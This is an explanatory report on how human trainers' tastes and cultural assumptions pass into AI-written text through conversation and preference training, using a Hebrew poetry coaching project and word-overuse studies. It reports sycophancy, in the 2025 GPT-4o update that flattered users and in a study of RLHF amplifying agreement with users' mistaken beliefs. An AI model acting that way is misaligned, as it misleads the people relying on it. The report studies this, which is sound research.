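# How trainers' preferences and cultural assumptions pass into AI writing

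## How does a person's feedback change what a language model writes?

Large language models, the computer programs that produce text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, owe much of their writing style to people. Some people wrote sample answers, while others picked the better of a model's answers or criticised its drafts in conversation. Researchers call them annotators, labelers or raters, depending on the job. This report uses "trainer" for anyone whose judgements, corrections or instructions steer what a model does. A skilled trainer can improve a model's writing, but may also pass on some of their own tastes and the assumptions of the culture they grew up in. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) raised this worry about their own project, in which they coached a model into producing a published book of Hebrew poems.

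Whether the worry is serious depends on how feedback gets into a model. It can enter through the text of a conversation or through further training, and the two differ a good deal in how long their effects last and whom they affect.

### Before any feedback

A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in a text. Its developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. Given a question, such a model continues the text rather than treating the question as something to answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant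 breeders' rights and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, replies to the same words with two sentences about Bush and his terms in office, then stops.

The difference shows in poetry too. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 for four-line poems about coffee, using both the base model and versions with further training. One poem from the base model opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends by shouting at the brain to wake up. One from the Tülu version opens with "Rich aroma fills the air" and closes like this:

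> Warm and dark, a soothing friend
> Lifting fog, till the day's end.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the later training as a kind of selection. The base model has learned from writing by people with all sorts of aims and levels of skill. Its developers want it to imitate only some of that writing, so someone has to choose which.

### Feedback in the conversation

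Suppose a poet is working with a model and gets the second coffee poem as a first draft. She replies that a friend does not lift fog, so the images in the last two lines conflict. She adds that the ending seems to be there for the rhyme, and asks the model to drop the rhyme and name one thing the coffee actually does. The model then writes a new version, which may be better.

This is in-context shaping, which changes the text the model is continuing but not its weights. The request, the draft and the critique now come before the new poem, and a poem that takes account of the critique is a more probable continuation than one that ignores it. In a fresh conversation without that text, the model may well write the soothing friend again.

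Trainers can extend the effect by keeping notes. The poet might ask the model to restate her lesson as a general rule, save the rule, and put it at the top of the next session. The effect then lasts as long as somebody keeps supplying the notes, and it reaches any conversation that includes them. Tohar and colleagues carried summaries from session to session in a similar way. Earlier research they cite found that results may depend on the format of the prompt and the order of the examples, so some of what looks like a trainer's influence could come from how the prompt was laid out.

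One advantage of this route is that anybody with the transcript can find the instruction "drop the rhyme" and recognise it as a matter of taste. The things the poet let pass without comment are harder to find, but they also matter.

### Feedback in the weights

The same poet then compares the two coffee poems side by side and prefers the one with the soothing friend to the one with the adenosine. The record of her choice contains the request, the chosen poem and the rejected one. The coffee poems stand in for two drafts that developers would usually take from a recent version of the model they are training. Some projects also let trainers mark how strongly they prefer one draft, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce the answer to chosen and rejected before training on it.

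People giving feedback are asked to choose between poems rather than write them, mostly because judging is much easier than writing. Many people who could never write a good poem can say which of two they would rather read.

Preference training uses such records to change a model's weights so that it produces outputs like those the trainers preferred. The best-known method comes from OpenAI, which used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps.

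1. Trainers write good answers to a set of requests, about 13,000 in this case, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. Trainers compare the model's own answers, here to some 33,000 requests, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers that people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
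3. The language model writes answers to a further batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After the second step, the reward model replaces the trainers and scores poems that none of them have seen.

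The procedure worked in OpenAI's tests, where trainers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO) as a simpler alternative that uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers but no separate reward model. Training raises the probability that the language model gives to the chosen poem and lowers the probability of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The adjustment is largest when the model currently ranks the rejected poem above the chosen one. The poet's taste matters just as much with this method, but her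 choice acts directly on the model that writes.

A choice carries much less information than a critique. Suppose a trainer picks one of two poems, and it rhymes, has a warm tone, uses everyday words and takes place at dawn. She may have cared about only one of these features, or liked none of them and disliked the other poem more. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and they may all be bad. The record doesn't include her reason. Over thousands of pairs, a reward model will pick up whatever features tend to go along with being chosen, whether or not any trainer would have defended them. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what is reduced to a single number: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, length and taste, the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the interface used for the comparison.

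Training a model on some people's feedback changes what it writes for everybody who uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with a new reward signal drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, and the thumbs data, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably made the problem worse. Presumably few of the people who pressed thumbs-up wanted a flattering model, since each was only rating an answer they liked.

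Feedback no longer comes only from people. In its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explained that Claude itself uses a written statement of values to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Human judgement still enters through the people who wrote the statement and through whatever earlier training shaped the model that does the ranking. The two routes also combine, since someone who coaches a commercial chatbot in conversation starts from a model whose weights other trainers have already shaped. When the poet asks for unrhymed lines and keeps getting couplets, she may be working against those trainers' preferences.

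### Skill, preference and cultural prior

The poet's critique of the coffee poem mixed together things that are worth pulling apart.

Her remark about the friend and the fog shows skill. She noticed a metaphor that breaks halfway through, and readers could accept the point whether they love or hate rhymed verse. Her request to "drop the rhyme" instead reflects a trainer preference, a tendency to favour one acceptable output over another. Rhymed poems about coffee are acceptable, as she would probably admit, but she likes free verse better.

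She never mentioned the poem's setting, which puts coffee at daybreak, as a private comfort before the day begins. It could have been a pot shared with guests in the evening, or the first cup after a day of fasting. If she assumed that a coffee poem is about dawn, she had no reason to remark on it. Such an assumption is a cultural prior, an idea of what is normal, good or meaningful that a person or a model brings from a culture, often without noticing. Cultural priors can also affect which holiday the family in a story gathers for, who counts as family, and whether the quarrel has to end in a reconciliation. In conversation, trainers pass them on mainly by saying nothing, since the model's default survives wherever it matches what the trainer already expects. In preference training, trainers can pass them on through their choices, if they keep picking the scene that needs no explaining.

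Skill may just be a preference that nearly everybody in the field shares. A surrealist, for example, could defend the fog-lifting friend. The boundary between skill and preference is a matter of degree, but it is still useful because it suggests a test. The same draft can be given to a trainer with different tastes and a different background to see which corrections that trainer also makes.

At least one study has tried to remove differences in skill and examine what remains. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, describes 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers screened out responses with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators favoured the same text. Four standard reward models picked the favoured text 52.7% of the time on average,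 where chance would give 50%. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before it decides reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but two others of that type reached only 50% to 63%.

The paper concludes that current preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors, which slightly overstates the results. Other people's choices had shaped these reward models, and Nvidia built one of the four, AceMath, to grade mathematics. A score near chance means that a reward model does not share these annotators' preferences, but it may have different ones. On Chinese poetry, AceMath agreed with the annotators 18.2% of the time and another standard model did so 81.8% of the time. This suggests opposed preferences more than a lack of preferences, though figures for a single genre rest on few texts.

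### A hard case: "avoid cliché"

A cliché is a phrase that readers have met too often, so what counts as one depends on what they have read. This is true even though "avoid cliché", one of the first lessons in the Hebrew workshop, sounds like advice about pure skill. Comparing a beautiful face to the moon is stock praise in classical Persian poetry, but an English reader who meets it for the first time might find it striking. The same reader might be tired of "a heart of stone".

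The advice seems to combine a skill, a preference and a cultural prior. The skill is noticing when a phrase no longer affects its intended readers. The preference is for surprise over recognition, which isn't universal. The rose and the nightingale recur throughout Persian lyric poetry, and part of the pleasure is in what each poet does with them. The cultural prior is the list of phrases that feel worn out, which comes from what the trainer has read.

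If the poet types only "avoid cliché", the model has to fill in the list of clichés from its training text, so the list largely reflects the model's assumptions. She supplies the list herself if she strikes out particular phrases or keeps rejecting drafts that contain them. *Beyond Correctness* shows how easily a scoring rule can look neutral while relying on such assumptions. Its annotators gave the top score for genuine creativity, a lower one for competent but predictable work, and a still lower one for text that follows a template, but what counts as predictable depends on the reader. The researchers evidently saw part of this difficulty, because they adapted the Chinese writing tasks to the rhetorical conventions of Mandarin and had native speakers judge the results.

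### No answer key

All of this applies to some extent to any kind of feedback, but most kinds can be checked against something other than the trainer's judgement. If an annotator marks a wrong sum as correct, a developer can catch the mistake by machine. Lambert contrasts asking a model who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer, with asking a trainer to choose between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different company's model. The trainer's own judgement is the standard for which poem is better, so no answer key can show whether that judgement is biased.

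Even the wording of the question can change which poem wins. West and Potts held contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models: the base model and two that had been trained further. Paid online annotators compared the poems in pairs. Some judged which was more original, some which was more pleasant, and some which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but the most pleasant on none and the most preferred on only one. Across the contests, preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

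West and Potts suggest that this could explain why trained models write agreeable verse. They reason that developers ask people what they prefer, and people tend to prefer what is pleasant. The study is small and did not vary the trainers or the question during training, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. The contests do show that annotators judging the same poems picked different winners depending on whether the researchers asked about originality or preference. A developer who collects training data has to choose a question before trainers see any poems.

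## What happened when two researchers taught a model to write poetry?

The Hebrew poetry project is useful for studying trainers' influence because the same two people gave all the feedback, and they gave it in conversation. The project started with a lecture in November 2024, when Amir Leshem, an engineer at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, showed an audience three poems and asked which one an AI had written. Most people couldn't tell, according to Bar-Ilan University's *When the AI Wondered Whether She Was Allowed to Call Herself ‘I’* (2026). But Vered Tohar, a literary scholar in the audience, told him afterwards that the answer was quite clear to her, and that the AI would write better poetry if he gave it better prompts.

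The two researchers then coached GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, in fourteen sessions of about two hours each over seven months. They never changed the model's weights. Tsahi Hayat, a communication researcher at Reichman University, designed the experiment that tested whether readers could tell the resulting poems from human ones.

### The workshop

Tohar and colleagues based their routine on the workshops where human poets learn. In each session, the trainers introduced one poetic principle and discussed it with the model. The model drafted poems applying the principle, the trainers criticised them in detail, and the model revised them. It then restated the principle in its own words and, at the end of the session, summarised what it had learned for use in later sessions. In some exercises the trainers asked the model to imitate existing poems, and in others they let it write independently.

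The early lessons were about avoiding clichés, varying the vocabulary and controlling punctuation. Later ones covered original metaphors, allusions to the Bible and other texts, and current events.

The trainers' taste could influence the poems when they chose the principles, decided what to criticise, and decided when a revision was good enough to stop. Less obviously, much of their advice reached later sessions as GPT-4's paraphrase, so a remark about one bad line could become a general rule that neither trainer had intended. Researchers studying trainers' influence would want to compare the critiques with the resulting rules.

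The choice of lessons also reflects a literary culture. Biblical allusion is an obvious lesson for someone who wants to write Hebrew poetry. A haiku workshop in Japan would more likely have taught words for the seasons instead.

Tohar and Leshem also decided to treat the model as a "poet in the making" with a feminine persona, and asked it to invent one. It proposed the name Naomi Efron and over time produced a short biography, a profile picture, images for a book cover and a poetic manifesto. But the idea that there should be a woman poet with a name, a face and a manifesto came from the trainers.

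By the end there were 50 Efron poems, averaging about 46 words each. The model wrote half of them during the sessions and half afterwards, without further critique. It also proposed how to group and order them for a book. A human editor at the digital publisher E-vrit removed a few poems and changed the order somewhat. E-vrit released the collection online in December 2025 as *The Notebook of the Eloquent Muse*.

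### Why the poems don't rhyme

The Efron poems are free verse, in the manner of contemporary Israeli poets such as Agi Mishol and Ronny Someck. The trainers had tried to teach the model rhyme and metre, with the formal verse of Haim Nahman Bialik and Nathan Alterman as the standard, but it didn't work, so the free verse was not simply a matter of their taste.

They blamed the fact that a language model produces one word after another, whereas a rhyming poet has to plan ahead. This explanation is probably wrong, or at least incomplete, because GPT-4 usually rhymes in English. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) collected 2,880 English poems from GPT-4 and as many from the older GPT-3.5. About 90% of the models' poems contained at least one end rhyme, against 65% of a large sample of human poems from two American poetry websites.

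Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also provides direct evidence of planning. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and examined its internal activity before it began the next line. The activity already included a representation of "rabbit", and the model ended the next line with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

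Researchers disagree about how many models plan rhymes ahead. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of 23 open models at the end of a first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and some of the words leading up to it, even in models with as few as one billion weights. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that several small models seem to pick the rhyme only as they write it, but leaves open the possibility that larger ones plan. GPT-4 is a large model, so that finding probably doesn't apply to it.

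A better explanation may lie in how models handle the sounds of languages other than English. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked models for Greek poems with particular kinds of rhyme. Across 26 requests, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 wrote no fully valid poem and Claude 3.7 wrote one. The standard was strict, and some of the failed poems did rhyme, but with the wrong type of rhyme. Still, the researchers point to two causes that would affect any rhyme: models read text in chunks that often split Greek words mid-syllable, and Greek can spell the same sound in several ways. Hebrew has a comparable problem, since its everyday spelling omits most vowels.

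The Greek experiment also suggests that the workshop lacked automatic checking. When a program checked the stress and sound of every rhyme and sent the errors back to the model, for up to fifteen attempts, Claude 3.7's share of valid poems rose to 73%. Changing a model's weights can help as well. In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small Arabic model on about 116,000 classical poems. The share of its poems that kept to the requested metre, as judged by an automatic classifier, rose from about 26% to 95%.

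The lack of rhyme, the most visible feature of the Efron style, reflects GPT-4's Hebrew more than its trainers' taste. Their taste still played some part, because a devoted follower of Alterman might have insisted on rhyme. They wrote that it was not essential to the project and carried on without it.

### The blind test

Hayat's experiment had 50 participants, 32 of them humanities students and 18 humanities graduates. Each read six poems, listened to a professional reader's recordings of them, and said whether a human or a machine had written each one. Three were Efron poems, drawn at random from 18 that the researchers had chosen from 30, and three came from a pool of 20 by established poets such as Nathan Zach. Participants did not know how many poems of each kind they would get.

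Participants called the human poems human in 81 of 150 judgements (54%) and the Efron poems human in 78 of 150 (52%). They were right about 51% of the time on average, roughly what coin flips would give.

This result doesn't show that the two sets of poems are equally good, or even that they seem equally human. Readers called the human poems human two percentage points more often than the machine poems, but the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −14 to +18. Put loosely, a true gap anywhere in that range would fit the data reasonably well. At the top end, readers would be right about 59% of the time, which would be a modest but real ability to tell the poems apart. At the bottom end, they would call the machine's poems human more often than the poets'.

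The interval is wide because the study was small. Given how much participants varied, a study of 50 people would detect a true gap four times out of five only if it were about 18 points or more. To show that two sets of poems are practically the same, researchers have to choose a gap small enough not to matter and show that the whole interval falls within it. If they chose five points, they would need, by a rough calculation, more than 600 participants at six poems each.

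Even a perfect tie on a large sample would show only that readers could not tell who wrote the poems. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reviews earlier tests, including one of *Deep-speare*, a 2018 system that wrote sonnets. Readers identified the author of these poems only 53% of the time, yet the human poems got higher ratings for emotion and readability. Tohar and colleagues say that their own test does not establish equal literary value.

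Some readers dismissed the published book too hastily. Bar-Ilan University quotes one who called it mediocre and another who declared the experiment a failure based on a single poem. Leshem doubts that many of the critics would have guessed the author if nobody had told them. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that the poems are good.

A bigger problem for the question of what trainers pass on is that the test doesn't measure the effect of the coaching. Readers were near chance with much weaker systems that nobody had coached. In a 2017 experiment with an older and far smaller type of network, readers misattributed 49% of the human poems and 54% of the machine's. Most of Leshem's audience failed to spot the AI poem in 2024, before the workshop began, though that is weak evidence, since two thirds of people would fail by guessing among three poems. Still, nothing in the blind test suggests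 that the Efron poems would have done worse without the fourteen sessions.

Readers can also miss clear differences between human and AI poems. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to judge whether English poems were written by humans or by three newer models. The participants were right 45% of the time. A fourth model, given a larger set of almost 6,000 poems, was right 90% of the time. Some of the human poems were easy to identify because they came from social media and used texting abbreviations. But the human poets also used a much larger vocabulary, about 13,600 different words, compared with between 5,900 and 8,500 for each of the models, even though the models had written more text. So the workshop may have affected the poems in ways that readers missed in the blind test but that an analysis of the text could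 show.

### Looking for the trainers in the poems

Tohar and colleagues counted the words in the Efron corpus that belong to each of eleven fields of meaning. Words for sound are the most common, with 61 occurrences, and words for nature are the least common, with 11. Tohar and colleagues describe the result as a cohesive and distinct poetic style. If the trainers shaped that style, some of the counts should match what they taught.

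None of the lessons the researchers list was about sound, yet sound is the biggest field of words in the corpus. About one word in every 41 is a sound word, and many of these refer to voices or silences. No lesson was about time either, but time words appear 37 times.

Both subjects are common in AI poems written without coaching. Walsh and colleagues found "echo" or "whisper" in 75% of their GPT-4 poems. Tohar and Leshem also used GPT-4, though in Hebrew rather than English and perhaps in a different version. The overlap is more in subject than in exact words, since the examples given for the Hebrew sound field are "voice", "silence" and "sound". Similar phrases appear in poems by newer models, where Biswas and colleagues found that "clock ticks", "clock without hands" and "echoes empty room" were among the most frequent. Their prompts included themes such as solitude and nostalgia, which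 invite such images, so the prompts may explain some of the similarity.

The same doubt applies to the metaphors. Tohar and colleagues consider turning abstract things into objects a main hallmark of Efron's style, with examples such as a "bag of silences" and a "drawer of years". This could well come from the lesson on original metaphors. But Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an essay about another blogger's analysis of AI fiction, describes joining the abstract to the concrete as common to several unrelated models. One of its examples is a shattered "jar of Sam's laughter". The trainers may have taught the device, or they may have seen it in a draft, liked it and kept it. In the second case they would still have influenced the book, but more as editors than as teachers.

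The table sets the four most telling counts beside the possible explanations.

| Field | Words | What in the workshop might explain it | What else might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 61 | No lesson on the list | GPT-4's English poems are full of echoes and whispers |
| Time | 37 | No lesson on the list | Uncoached models often write about clocks |
| Writing about writing | 31 | Every session was a conversation about how to write | The corpus includes a prologue and a manifesto |
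| Nature | 11 | The lesson on clichés may have driven out stock images | The subjects of the poems, or GPT-4's habits in Hebrew |

The trainers' influence seems most likely in the writing about writing. For months they told the model that it was becoming a poet, asked it to explain its choices and had it pick a name. The words "name" and "naming" appear 12 times. One poem, "My Name in a Voice Not Mine", is about whether the speaker is allowed to say "I". Leshem describes such self-reference as an early sign of self-awareness, but the workshop is a simpler explanation. A human student who had to invent a pen name, write a manifesto and justify every line would probably also write poems about names and writing.

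Pronoun use is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Walsh and colleagues found that GPT poems use "we" and "us" more than human poems do, and "I" and "me" less. In the Efron corpus, "I" and "me" occur 33 times, and Tohar and colleagues list no field for "we". A persona with a biography would be expected to shift a model from "we" towards "I". But Hebrew verbs often mark person in their endings, so counting pronouns misses many first-person references.

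The poems may show traces of other lessons too. One contrast that Tohar and colleagues mention is between sirens and breathing. In Israel sirens warn of rocket attacks, so this contrast could come from the lesson on current events. It would also show a cultural assumption passing into the poems, because a trainer in Israel wouldn't have to explain what the siren is for.

### How firm is the "default style"?

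Much of this argument rests on the claim that AI poems have a default style. The evidence for this is strong for GPT-4 in English. Walsh and colleagues asked for poems in 24 forms and on about 40 subjects, and 60% of GPT-4's stanzas had four lines, compared with 17% in the human sample. GPT-4 often wrote rhymed quatrains in regular iambic meter even when the request ruled them out. When asked for a limerick, it once wrote five of these quatrains about smartphones and "Russian bots".

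It is less certain how far this applies to other models. *Between Predictability and Randomness* (2025) finds similarly conventional images in lines by a language model, such as "whispers lost in the breeze". *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, one writer's collection of AI drafts from 2022 to 2025, describes a decline and recovery. Early versions of GPT-3 wrote strange, dark verse and could not reliably rhyme. The chatbots that followed, including GPT-4, could write little except greeting-card rhymes, and more varied verse returned only around late 2024. If that account is right, the Hebrew trainers were coaching a model with an unusually strong default style, and the same lessons might change a current model more noticeably.

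Claims that all models write alike also deserve some suspicion. A 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" had 25 models each write a metaphor about time 50 times, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and eleven further topics, and found more than two clusters for every topic. It also notes that the earlier paper had no human answers for comparison. People asked for a metaphor about time might mostly write about rivers too.

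The Efron analysis has the same gap, because Tohar and colleagues call the frequency of the word "between" unusual but give no figure for other Hebrew poetry. They could have started by counting the same eleven fields in the 20 poems by established poets that they already had for the blind test.

### The missing comparisons

Nobody can say with confidence which features of the poems came from the trainers, because the project had only one model, one pair of trainers and one set of lessons.

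The most important comparison is with GPT-4 before any coaching. If a fresh conversation had produced Hebrew poems that featured silence and drawers just as often, the trainers would deserve little credit or blame for those features. Rhymed greetings about the heart would instead have suggested that the workshop had a large effect. Including the uncoached poems in the blind test as a third group would also have shown whether coaching made the poems harder to recognise.

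Tohar and Leshem were the only trainers, so their own tastes can't be separated from the corrections any competent teacher of Hebrew poetry would have made. They also used only one curriculum, so the effect of what they taught can't be separated from the effect of simply revising a lot. Revision alone could have a large effect. *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* describes a process in which several models proposed ten ways to finish a poem, rated each one, wrote out the best, and then criticised and rewrote it line by line at least twice. The models did most of the criticising, so a loop of draft, critique and revision doesn't need a professor of literature, though it's unclear how much one would improve it.

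The model wrote half the corpus under the trainers' supervision and half later, when they could influence it only through the accumulated conversation and summaries. Comparing the two halves would be useful and require no new poems, since features that fade in the second half would be good candidates for ones the trainers had been actively maintaining. Tohar and colleagues report only totals, not separate figures for each half.

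The two researchers list the risk of passing on their own preferences and cultural assumptions among the study's limitations. For future work, they propose testing a more diverse set of trainers, trying alternative curricula, and preregistering the criteria for choosing the texts in an evaluation, which means publishing those criteria before anyone sees the results.

The first two proposals would help to separate the trainers' tastes from their lessons, and the third would stop researchers from picking a model's most convincing poems for the test, even unintentionally. None of the proposals includes an uncoached model for comparison. Without one, an experiment with ten pairs of trainers could show that the pairs differ from one another, but not whether anything their ten books had in common came from good teaching or from GPT-4 itself. This comparison would also be the easiest to add, since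 it only requires opening a new conversation and asking for poems in Hebrew.

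## How does a slight preference become a strong habit?

The trainers in the Hebrew workshop knew what they liked and argued for it. People who rate answers for a commercial model often have much weaker opinions about style. Someone comparing two summaries of a medical study may pick the one with "underscores" in it only slightly more than half the time, and may not notice the word. Yet the trained model can use some words dozens of times as often as before. The mathematics of preference training explains part of that increase, though probably less than many people assume.

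### From votes to habits

To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every text has a hidden score, its reward, and that the bigger the gap between two rewards, the more reliably people pick the higher one. Rafailov and colleagues apply it to language models in a form that comes down to this:

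> log-odds of choosing A over B = reward of A − reward of B

Odds are the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one contains a certain word, and trainers choose the one with the word 52.4% of the time. The odds are 52.4/47.6, or 1.10, and the log-odds are 0.096, so the word adds 0.096 to the reward.

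When the developers then train the model to earn high rewards, a number called β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from its old behaviour. A high β keeps the model close to where it started, and a low β lets the rewards move it further. The best possible outcome of this trade-off has a simple form:

> new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, which undoes the logarithm. For any two texts, training multiplies the odds that the model writes the higher-reward one rather than the other by exp(reward gap ÷ β). With a gap of 0.096 and a β of 0.1, that is exp(0.96), or about 2.6. If the model wrote the two summaries equally often before training, it writes the one with the word 72% of the time afterward.

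A β of 0.1 raises the trainers' odds to the tenth power. A model that started with even odds would copy the trainers' own split only at a β of 1.

| β | Training multiplies the odds by | Share with the favoured word, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |

The lower values are realistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a β of 0.1 for Meta's Llama 3 models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) mostly used 0.05, but at that setting one of its models began counting "1, 2, 3" or repeating itself at the end of its answers, so β was raised to 0.2 for that model.

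Developers want amplification because it makes preference training work. If trainers pick the correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 59,000. But the formula amplifies a liking for "underscores" in the same way as a liking for correct answers. It also amplifies slight dislikes, so a word that trainers choose 48% of the time falls from half of the texts to 31%.

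### What the calculation leaves out

The 72% figure describes an ideal case, in which one reward per text can represent all the trainers and the developers have enough comparisons to measure a gap of 0.096 precisely. In practice, trainers may disagree with each other. Real pairs of answers also differ in many ways at once, so a preference this faint could easily get lost. Training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Cultivating Pluralism*, for example, generally used the version of its model saved after a single pass through the data.

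The effect also depends on how often the model already used the variant. One that it used 1% of the time rises only to about 2.6% at a β of 0.1, so a slight preference alone can't turn a rare word into a constant one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result under similar idealisations. Roughly, training makes a trait more common exactly when the old model's answers with that trait get a bigger exponential boost, on average, than its answers without it. Training can amplify a bias only if the reward already contains it. They studied sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem applies to any measurable trait of a text, including its style.

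They also tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they produced 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This method selects among finished answers and doesn't change the model's weights, but it follows the same logic.

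### Do trainers like the words that models overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the slight preference itself, beginning with words that a model might have picked up from its trainers. To find these words, they took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were widespread, and cut each in half. They then had Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue the first halves, using both the base model and the Instruct version, which had been through preference training.

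The base model used the word "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the Instruct model used it 51.4 times, a rise of more than 8,000%. That percentage is imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, but the Instruct model used it more than a hundred times. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

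For the second step, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how many favoured words it contained, giving more weight to the words whose use had risen most, and picked 30 pairs that differed widely in score but were almost equal in length. They recruited 400 people online from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire trainers there. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and said which version they preferred overall.

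The analysis left out almost half of the recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks. In the 4,039 remaining ratings, people preferred the versions rich in the listed words by 52.4% to 47.6%. By a simple test, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if people were choosing at random.

That test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but its very large test statistic compares that figure with zero, not with 50%. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. The preference is plausible but less certain than the paper concludes. Amplification also magnifies the uncertainty. At a β of 0.1, the favoured version's share would be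 43% at the low end of the interval and 90% at the high end.

"Nuanced", the word that rose most, is also the hardest to explain this way. In pairs where the word-rich version contained "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. For a rare word to become more than 80 times as frequent at a β of 0.1, trainers would have to prefer texts containing it about 61% of the time. Perhaps Meta's trainers did prefer them that often. Juzek and Ward suggest that by 2025, readers may have learned to associate "nuanced" with chatbots and turned against it. But much of the rise may also have come from something other than trainers' votes.

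A habit can also come directly from the sample answers an Instruct model learns from, since preference training is only one of the differences between it and its base model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

What people ask for can also matter. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, found that a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, used "delve into" about 178 times as often as it appears in a large collection of mostly human text. Mahapatra attributes this to people asking models for formal explanations, which have always contained more of these phrases than ordinary writing. The study compared four base models with their Instruct versions and found no statistically significant difference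 in how far their style departed from the human text. But the departure more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a sample this small can't rule out a large effect of later training.

### Is "delve" African English?

A popular explanation for chatbot vocabulary is that companies hired trainers in Africa, where "delve" is an ordinary word in the business English of countries such as Nigeria. The Guardian's technology newsletter proposed this in April 2024, and many others have repeated it since.

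The evidence that ChatGPT's overused words come from a particular national variety of English is weak. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched collections of English from different countries for 21 of these words and found no sign that they were especially common in any national variety. The result is inconclusive because most of the collections contain only about a million words, and a rare word might appear in one only a handful of times.

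Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment doesn't settle it either, although nine out of ten recruits were African. Nobody showed the same pairs to people in Britain or the United States, who might also have split 52 to 48. Juzek and Ward also didn't test "delve", because they had removed every version containing the most notorious chatbot words. They had included it in a smaller experiment for their earlier paper. The results were inconclusive, though participants seemed to grow wary of abstracts that opened with the word.

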